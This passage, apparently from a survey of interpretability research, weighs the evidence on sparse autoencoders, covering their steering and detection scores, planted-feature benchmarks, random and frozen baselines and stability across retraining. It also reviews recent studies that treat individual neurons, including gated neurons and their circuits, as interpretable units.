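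Much of the shortfall in detection came from the automated labels, since choosing latents with labelled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automated labels often describe specific tokens and miss more abstract meanings. But counting words did almost as well as the better-chosen latents, so detection scores may be weak evidence about the network's internal features. Choosing latents for detection did not improve steering, as expected if input and output roles often differ. The gap between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe.

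Other comparisons were also unfavourable for SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs did worse than simple linear probes at detection, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, even when the probes had very few training examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and gave SAE research a lower priority.

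Defenders of sparse autoencoders answer that AxBench used badly chosen latents. Arad and colleagues repeated its steering test on the 9-billion-parameter model and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Steering score for SAEs | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Repeated with filtering | 0.546 | 0.470 |

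They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but some of it appeared before they filtered anything, which they suggest may be due to different instructions or inconsistent ratings. Filtering itself multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Each concept had only one latent, so discarding a latent also removed its concept from the score. The scores for competing methods covered all the concepts. The result shows that some latents are good for steering, but not that SAEs can steer towards any given concept as well as LoRA can.

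Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automated labels with topic tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts. They matched latents to these tags and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these latents scored close to LoRA's AxBench result on several forums, but still below prompting. Adding Arad and colleagues' output score to the selection helped only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that latents chosen by their activating texts alone usually had the matching effect on output. This suggests that careful labeling can identify latents whose two roles agree, although the study covered only the best matches in two layers.

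*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour were not always the best for steering. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so using several parts of a split feature may help.

All these improvements need extra selection, and sometimes labelled data, which removes part of the SAE's original appeal. SAEs keep one clear advantage because they can suggest properties nobody thought to look for. A probe for base64 would not have revealed a separate response to base64-encoded text. In its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic calls SAEs valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour in its models, such as signs that a model recognises a test. Its researchers look for active latents in transcripts of worrying behaviour, then investigate them.

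SAEs can be difficult to use in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands of latent activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words. One remedy is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and train the SAE on the averages. When a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9, the strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the SAE trained on averages had a latent for wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model chose the latents from the averaged version as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to identify the right turn among ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with those latents and 95% with the ordinary ones. These tests measure how well latents describe a turn, and showing that the latents have a causal role would require separate evidence.

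### Training on the network's computation

Two variants change the training objective so that it depends on the network's own computation. An end-to-end SAE passes its reconstruction through the rest of the network during training and penalises changes in the final output. Reconstructing the disconnected unit in the three-unit network would not reduce this penalty, but dropping a small, influential component would increase it. However, the output depends on all the active latents together, so matching it doesn't establish what each latent does. The reconstruction could also produce the right output through a pathway that the original activations don't use. Also penalising differences in later activations can reduce this risk.

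A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse set of latents, so it approximates the layer's computation rather than reconstructing activations at one point. This makes functional roles easier to trace. Researchers can calculate from the weights how strongly a latent in one transcoder feeds a latent in a later one through the residual stream, although attention and rescaling complicate the full path. Leask and colleagues cite work that used transcoders to simplify analysis of a GPT-2 circuit that compares numbers.

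A transcoder can still match a layer's outputs while computing them differently from the layer, as the competing accounts of the modular addition network's multiplier illustrate. Both variants also penalise having many active latents. If one latent can replace separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", the sparsity penalty favours the single latent, even when the output is exactly right.

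## Tests against known features, random baselines and retraining

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against the right answers, but they can test the method indirectly. They can build artificial activations from features they have chosen and see whether an SAE finds those features. They can also replace part of the SAE, or the whole network, with random numbers, which leaves little or nothing learned to find. If the usual scores stay high, those scores are poor evidence of learned features. Finally, they can retrain the SAE with different starting weights or a different amount of data and count how many latents reappear.

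### Planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions. Each direction was present on 0.625% of inputs, so an input contained about 20 of them. The test suited the SAEs because the activations were sparse sums of directions, the features occurred independently, and each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

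Three of the four SAE types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the planted features. Korznikov and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Only three of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8 to any latent of the BatchTopK SAE. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other three SAEs had learned a different solution. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, while BatchTopK only fixes the average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

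The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows how such alternatives are possible. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees gives a dictionary that can still reconstruct every input perfectly, even though none of its directions matches a true feature. Feature A, at (1, 0), is now the sum of (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). The only sign of the mismatch is that reconstructing A takes two latents instead of one.

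In a second version of the test, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. The most common occurred on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features.

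*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some tended to occur together, and most belonged to hierarchies in which a specific feature could occur only with its parent, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, to mimic SAEs for language models, which probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The best SAEs detected planted features with an F1 score of about 0.88 (the score penalises both misses and false alarms), while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974.

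Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one at a time, reconstructed their inputs best but recovered features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance and recovered the features less well.

The two studies' results differ on which SAE type is best. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, which did not include plain TopK. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark, TopK came first of the four types they tested and Matryoshka came last. The two studies measured recovery differently, which may explain some of the difference.

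### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three baselines that restrict what training can change. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. The soft-frozen decoder can change each direction, but must keep its cosine similarity to the random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

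They trained all of these on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of text. Besides reconstruction, they used three tests. The interpretability score measured how well a latent's description predicted which of 100 new texts would activate it. Sparse probing measured how well the single best latent could detect a concept, such as a profession. Causal editing copied selected latents from one input to another. An ideal edit would make the model place Paris in Japan and still say that Parisians speak French.

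The paper's summary reports that the baselines matched trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from different baselines, however, as the detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs show:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
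| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder did well at probing but badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 statistical comparisons on each measure, across two models and several layers. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines matched the trained SAEs, but many of the gaps are surprisingly small. The baselines were also competitive with TopK SAEs, so TopK's success with planted features did not carry over to a real model.

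### How random directions score well

One reason is the size of the dictionary. Sparse probing uses labelled examples to pick the best of 73,728 latents, and among that many, some random ones will correlate with almost any concept. Causal editing trains a mask that selects which latents to copy. The dictionary has 32 latents for each of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma's activations, so training can probably find a combination that moves the activations in a useful direction even if no single latent means anything.

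The baselines are also only partly random. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active. The encoder determines this, and both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline is therefore the fairer comparison for these scores. It did worse at probing, and only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal. Suppose a latent starts in the random direction *r*, and a feature of the network has the direction *f*, at right angles to *r*. Training can move the latent to 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, which meets the limit of at least 0.8 cosine similarity to *r* and has a similarity of 0.6 to the feature. A latent can carry information about a feature at a similarity below 0.8, though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that it has practically no chance of starting at 0.8 or above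 for a given feature. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the similarity to *f* could reach only about 0.31, yet the causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681, so what the decoder learned can't fully explain the high scores.

Another weakness of the editing score is that an edit that does nothing would score 0.5, because the score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored 0.491 to 0.509. These similar scores show only that neither the SAE nor the baselines edited successfully.

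### Whether the autoencoders or the metrics are at fault

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the metrics by applying them to SAEs trained on planted features. The comparison included a perfect SAE, which any sound metric should rank first because its latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features.

In the spurious correlation removal test, researchers train a probe on examples where two concepts always coincide, such as being a doctor and being male. They then ablate the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measure how much of the bias disappears. At its standard setting, the metric ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. When Chanin ablated 500 latents instead of 10, SAEs that had recovered the features better tended to score worse, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

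Sparse probing did much better, and its scores generally rose with recovery of the planted features. But with 16 latents per probe, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Accuracy was too close to its maximum to separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. This could also help explain why frozen baselines score so close to trained SAEs.

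So the metrics are partly at fault, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs. The metrics are harder to blame for the poor results in their planted-feature experiment, which used none of them and instead compared the SAEs' directions with the correct ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise blame the SAEs and their training, since every feature in their data was linear by construction. Defenders of SAEs can still argue that artificial data may lack some structure that makes real features easier to find, but nobody can check this without knowing the real features.

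### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Another baseline randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They kept the trained token embeddings in some of these versions and randomised them in others. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that even two occurrences of the same token had unrelated inputs.

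Interpretability scores here measured how well a latent's description predicted the tokens that activate it. The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, and close to chance for the noise control. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

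Random weights don't erase the structure of the text. If an activation is a sparse sum of features, *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths and *D* the directions, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and therefore just as sparse. This means an SAE can find a latent for the word "the" in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random non-linear layers make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

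Latents from trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all of a latent's activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks, entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it was usually lower and did not rise with depth, so most latents seemed to detect only one or a few tokens. A single-token latent in a trained network is therefore weak evidence of learned computation, even if its description is accurate. The comparison also partly supports SAEs, because their latents from trained networks captured something that random networks lack and that the interpretability score did not measure.

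### Training again with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed that determines the starting weights. Because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, they matched latents across each pair with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with encoder weights and once with decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows directions up to about 45 degrees apart.

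Two SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its closest match in another run responded to fragments of words. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their latents, and longer training increased the overlap.

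Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared in other runs. They used a looser matching rule, which compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same latent in another run. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With longer training, the share of these unstable latents fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

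Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction affected the network's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents because these were active less often. The descriptions of unstable latents also tended to concern surface details, such as word fragments and punctuation.

But an unstable latent is not necessarily an error. The unstable latents from different runs occupied similar subspaces, which suggests that each run divided the same region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this by planting 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When several of these 20 features are present together, the SAE receives only their sum. Many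 sets of directions in the plane can produce the same sums, so the SAEs could not consistently identify the directions of the individual features.

Retraining also revealed a failure that interpretability scores did not show. On a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable across retraining, but the latents' descriptions could still score highly.

### Training again with less data

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Many of the usual scores hardly depended on the amount of data. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B, going from 5 million to 500 million tokens raised the interpretability score only from 0.703 to 0.712 and lowered the causal editing score from 0.657 to 0.641. Sparse probing improved more, from 0.756 to 0.805.

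The latents themselves changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's matching method to compare each smaller run with the 500-million-token version:

| SAE type and training tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK, 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU, 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
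| ReLU, 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The middle column is weak evidence that two runs found the same feature. In one matched pair with low similarity, the latent from the small run responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and code. Both latents were number 2,782 in their dictionaries, and another of the three published examples also had the same number in both runs. These matching numbers would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose warn that a shared seed can inflate agreement, so even the stricter figures may be too high.

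Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions and given enough data, a run on a fixed fraction of the data will find the same features as a run on all of it. Two of these conditions are demanding: the training objective must have only one best set of features, and training must come close to finding it. The rotated triangle and the features in a plane show why we can't assume that either condition holds.

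Even within one SAE, a latent may not stay active when the same idea is worded differently. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with paraphrases on TopK SAEs for GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. When they raised the number of active latents per input from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Rare latents often barely make the top *k*, so a small change in the activations can push them out. Some of them may detect specific wording, though, and those should switch off when the wording changes.

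### Stable but wrong features

Agreement between training runs can rule out accidents of a single run, but not errors common to all runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the training data, an SAE can't reliably separate them by reconstruction alone.

Suppose a network represents legal subject matter along (1, 0) and formal style along (0, 1), and later layers use the two separately. If the two features always occur together and with equal strength in the SAE's training data, every activation lies along (1, 1). As in the absorption example, the sparsity penalty then favours a single latent in the direction (0.71, 0.71) over two separate latents. The same latent would appear with every seed and any amount of similar data. It would have a clear description, such as "legal documents", and steering with it would make text more legal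 and more formal. Its cosine similarity to each true direction is 0.71, so it would count as a match for both at a threshold of 0.7.

Absorption and hedging can produce errors that recur across training runs, because the sparsity penalty or a shortage of latents pushes every run towards the same mixture of features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, none of the SAEs recovered the planted features perfectly, but most SAE types scored almost the same across five seeds, which suggests that the errors were systematic rather than the result of unlucky starting weights.

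The type of SAE whose latents are most consistent across retraining may not be the most accurate. JumpReLU SAEs had fewer unstable latents than TopK SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, but they recovered far fewer of Korznikov and colleagues' planted features than TopK SAEs did. The two results come from different data sets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Retraining on the original data would never reveal the mixed latent in the legal example. Researchers would need inputs that separate the two properties, such as a formal wedding invitation or a casual message about a lawsuit. The latent would be active on both, though more weakly than on a contract. Researchers could then patch the direction for each property separately and see whether different later components respond.

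## Evidence from the roles of individual neurons

Researchers can study a network's MLP neurons without training a second network, so they avoid the splitting, absorption and instability that affect SAE latents. But for several years they paid little attention to neurons, because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several studies from 2026 argue that the roles of most neurons can be described briefly if researchers consider the effects of a neuron's activation as well as the inputs that produce it.

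### Why researchers left neurons and came back

Early studies of vision networks found neurons that matched recognisable things. Then researchers found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The most famous responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, seemed to explain these neurons and implied that individual neurons were the wrong units to study.

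The first surveys of language models supported this view. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that neurons in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 one-layer transformer were rated poorly. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, lists two further reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, also seemed to involve many neurons at once.

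Researchers returned to neurons partly because learned dictionaries had their own problems. For example, an SAE's reconstruction leaves an error that nobody can interpret, and each new model needs a new SAE. Cammarata thinks researchers also returned because better tools and newer architectures have made neurons easier to understand.

### What a gated neuron adds to the residual stream

A ReLU neuron has one set of input weights, and its activation is never negative. Many current language models use gated neurons instead, which have two sets. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe the common SwiGLU version. If *x* is the list of numbers that the neuron reads, it adds

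Swish(*w*_gate · *x*) × (*w*_in · *x*) × *w*_out

to the residual stream, where Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)) is a smooth approximation of a ReLU. The first two factors multiply to a single number, the neuron's activation. The output vector *w*_out is fixed, so the neuron can only add more or less of it, or subtract it. Suppose the gate's weighted sum is 2 or −2 and the other sum is 3 or −3:

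| Gate | Input | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (open) | 3 | 5.28 | adds *w*_out |
| 2 (open) | −3 | −5.28 | subtracts *w*_out |
| −2 (closed) | 3 | −0.72 | subtracts a little of *w*_out |
| −2 (closed) | −3 | 0.72 | adds a little of *w*_out |

Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron usually has little effect when its gate is closed. When the gate is open, the sign of the other sum determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. A gated neuron can therefore have two different roles, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

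Gerstner and Schütze show how much this matters with a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. The neuron's output vector closely matches the token "again". In 67.7% of its activations, the gate was open and the input was negative, even though its gate and input weights are similar, which would normally give both sums the same sign and make the activation positive. In these cases the neuron lowers the score of "again", and in the strongest ones the next word was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "later".

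The clearest pattern appeared when both sums were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. The product of two negatives is positive, so the neuron promotes "again". In the strongest cases, "again" was often the correct next word or a plausible one, as after "once". When both sums were positive, the top examples had no obvious pattern. A tool that recorded only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed the connection with "again", because activations stay small when the gate is closed.

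### Circuits made of neurons

A practical argument for SAEs was that circuits made of latents were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this advantage came largely from how earlier studies had made the comparison. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons, on sentences whose verb must agree with the subject, such as "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence types, they chose a circuit using 300 sentence pairs and tested it on 40 others.

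They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the logit difference between the two verb forms remained, scaled so that ablating everything scores 0 and the whole model scores 1. They also ablated the circuit and kept the rest, which should score near 0 if the circuit includes everything that matters.

Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, the sum of what all its neurons write. The coordinates of that sum are as arbitrary as those of the residual stream. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap came from the method for estimating each neuron's effect. Arora and colleagues replaced the usual method, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, with one called RelP:

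effect ≈ (activation on this sentence − activation on its partner) × gradient

RelP computes the gradient in a single pass, treating attention patterns and the non-linear parts of the neurons as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. For example, if the quantities are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its gradient gives 6 for both, a total of 12, which is twice their actual product. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, and neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits.

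A small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons, so Arora and colleagues also looked at what the neurons do. They asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They used RelP to select 257 neurons, then sorted 23 that had meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

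The researchers had picked the neurons by hand and chosen a separate constant for each group, so a change in the output is weak evidence by itself. The specific kind of change is more convincing, as is a test of one "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different cities. Changing that neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The neuron's automatic description covered only what activates it, the word "is" in references to state capitals, while steering showed how it affects the output.

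### Reading a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap use a neuron's output as the main evidence of its role. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about a password-cracking tool and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John.

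The sign matters here too. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds "John" by subtracting its output vector. Anyone who interpreted the output vector without checking the activation's sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses the name.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with a tool they call the J-lens, and looked for neurons that add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream. A neuron whose output vector mixed "John" with "banana", for example, would promote both whenever it promoted either. They found this kind of mixing in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, whereas it should be common if neurons combined features arbitrarily.

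The architecture guarantees part of this consistency, because a neuron has only one output vector, but the finding that this vector usually makes sense as a single concept is empirical. The condition "at once" also allows other kinds of polysemanticity. For example, a neuron could add "John" at one pole and something unrelated at the other, because it would never add both at once.

Shone and Dunlap also revisit the other two objections. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Recalling a fact does involve many neurons, and usually many of them must change before the model gets the fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Ablating one of them might therefore have little effect even if its role is clear, much as removing GPT-2's name movers barely lowered the model's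 performance.

Shone and Dunlap's companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the input determines when and how strongly the network adds a fixed direction. Neurons chosen by both their triggers and their outputs steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

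### Grouping a neuron's activations by function

The most detailed study of single neurons is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues first tested which activations matter by ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every pass. The model's loss, which measures its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This justifies concentrating on strong activations, though doing so could miss some roles. For example, the OLMo neuron's clearest link with "again" appeared when its gate was closed and its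 activation was small. Part of the Goodfire study is about restoring reasoning with such "double-negative activations", so at least some weak activations seem to matter.

To work out what each strong activation does, Tigges and colleagues next traced its subcircuit, which consists of the earlier neurons that drive it and the later neurons that use it. An ordinary analysis would instead check whether the texts that activate a neuron are about the same thing. They used the subcircuits to identify the neuron's computational functions, then grouped those functions by meaning into what they call modes. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. The others had only a few important modes.

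Any grouping method can produce a small number of groups, so the counts for neurons need a baseline. Tigges and colleagues use random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of a layer's neurons with no expected role in the trained network. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the low counts would come from the method, much as Korznikov and colleagues' random SAE directions scored well on several metrics. Fewer modes for neurons would be evidence that training treats them as units, but not that they are the best units, because other directions that the network uses might have fewer modes still.

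In the last part of the study, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model then used only a description to make predictions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the neuron will be strongly active in a passage or whether the passage is random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and put the predictions in place of the real values | recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablation |
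| Write text that activates the neuron | stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The 95% figure comes from an easy comparison, because random text rarely resembles the text that activates a given neuron. The description "mentions of Colorado" would separate the Colorado neuron's passages from random ones even if the neuron also responded to Utah. High accuracy on a balanced test can also mean many false alarms in practice. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of each kind, the neuron will be strongly active in fewer than 2% of the passages the judge picks out.

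Simulation is a harder test because the predicted activations have to work inside the network. If ablating a neuron does 10 units of damage and this method can repair at most 8, then a description that recovers 73% of the repairable damage repairs 5.8 units. The score therefore measures how much of the neuron's useful behaviour the description captures, but it covers only strong activations and is a share of the repairable damage, which is less than the total.

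### Whether function removes polysemanticity or redefines it

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on how one defines a single concept. Switching the criterion from meaning to function could therefore reveal something about neurons or only change how we count what they represent.

Finding a single role for the "John" neuron is a discovery, because the neuron contributes the same thing to the next word in texts on two different subjects. It seemed polysemantic since the texts were classified by subject, which does not matter for that step. Cammarata gives a similar example of a Titanic neuron that seemed to have several unrelated roles. In many of these cases, the next word turned out to be "boat", which the analysis had missed because it covered only the preceding text.

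Other neurons may have one output with two uses. Suppose a neuron N has an activation of 1 on texts about Colorado and on texts about tornadoes. Earlier parts of the network also supply *a*, which is 1 in texts about places, and *b*, which is 1 in texts about weather. Two later neurons compute

P = ReLU(N + *a* − 1) and Q = ReLU(N + *b* − 1)

On a text about Colorado, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, P is 1 and Q is 0. On a text about tornadoes, these values are reversed. The network as a whole always distinguishes the two subjects, but N alone carries no information about which one is present. N is 1 in both texts, so copying its activation from one to the other would change nothing. Describing N as a neuron with two modes explains how the network resolves the ambiguity, but it does not make N monosemantic. Anyone who used N by itself to detect Colorado would get false positives from texts about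 tornadoes.

Grouping by function therefore removes one kind of polysemanticity and describes the other more precisely. The last step of the procedure still depends on meaning, because modes are semantic groupings of functions. Deciding whether "cities in Colorado" and "ski resorts in Colorado" make one mode or two takes as much judgement as deciding whether a layer represents red cubes or redness and cubeness. The functional approach still has an advantage, because experimenters can test whether later neurons respond differently to two activations, but they cannot determine by experimenting on a network whether two topics are related in meaning.

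### The case against superposition

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. His main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied many of the early examples of such neurons. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a neuron for cars seemed to pass its signal into neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, believing that the network had spread "car" across unrelated neurons so that later ones could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no published circuit that spreads out a feature and later recovers it.

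He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer had been interpretable, but he judged 99–100% of those in the new version easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share neurons, the smaller networks should have had more neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of features. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind.

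Cammarata attributes most of what remains to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role grows by small, related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could not tell why these belong together. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand an estimated 2–4%. He warns that these shares depend on how far the audit goes into weak activations and on what counts as one job.

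The experiment with different sizes is the strongest part of the case because the two explanations predict different results. However, it covers only one family of image classifiers, and Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did learn superposition when features were rare enough. The estimate for language models depends on human and automated judgements of relatedness. A judge who counts "do it yourself" as an offshoot of "iy" may also find a connection between an arbitrary pair. Tracking how a neuron develops during training is a better check, since it can show whether each step led to the next.

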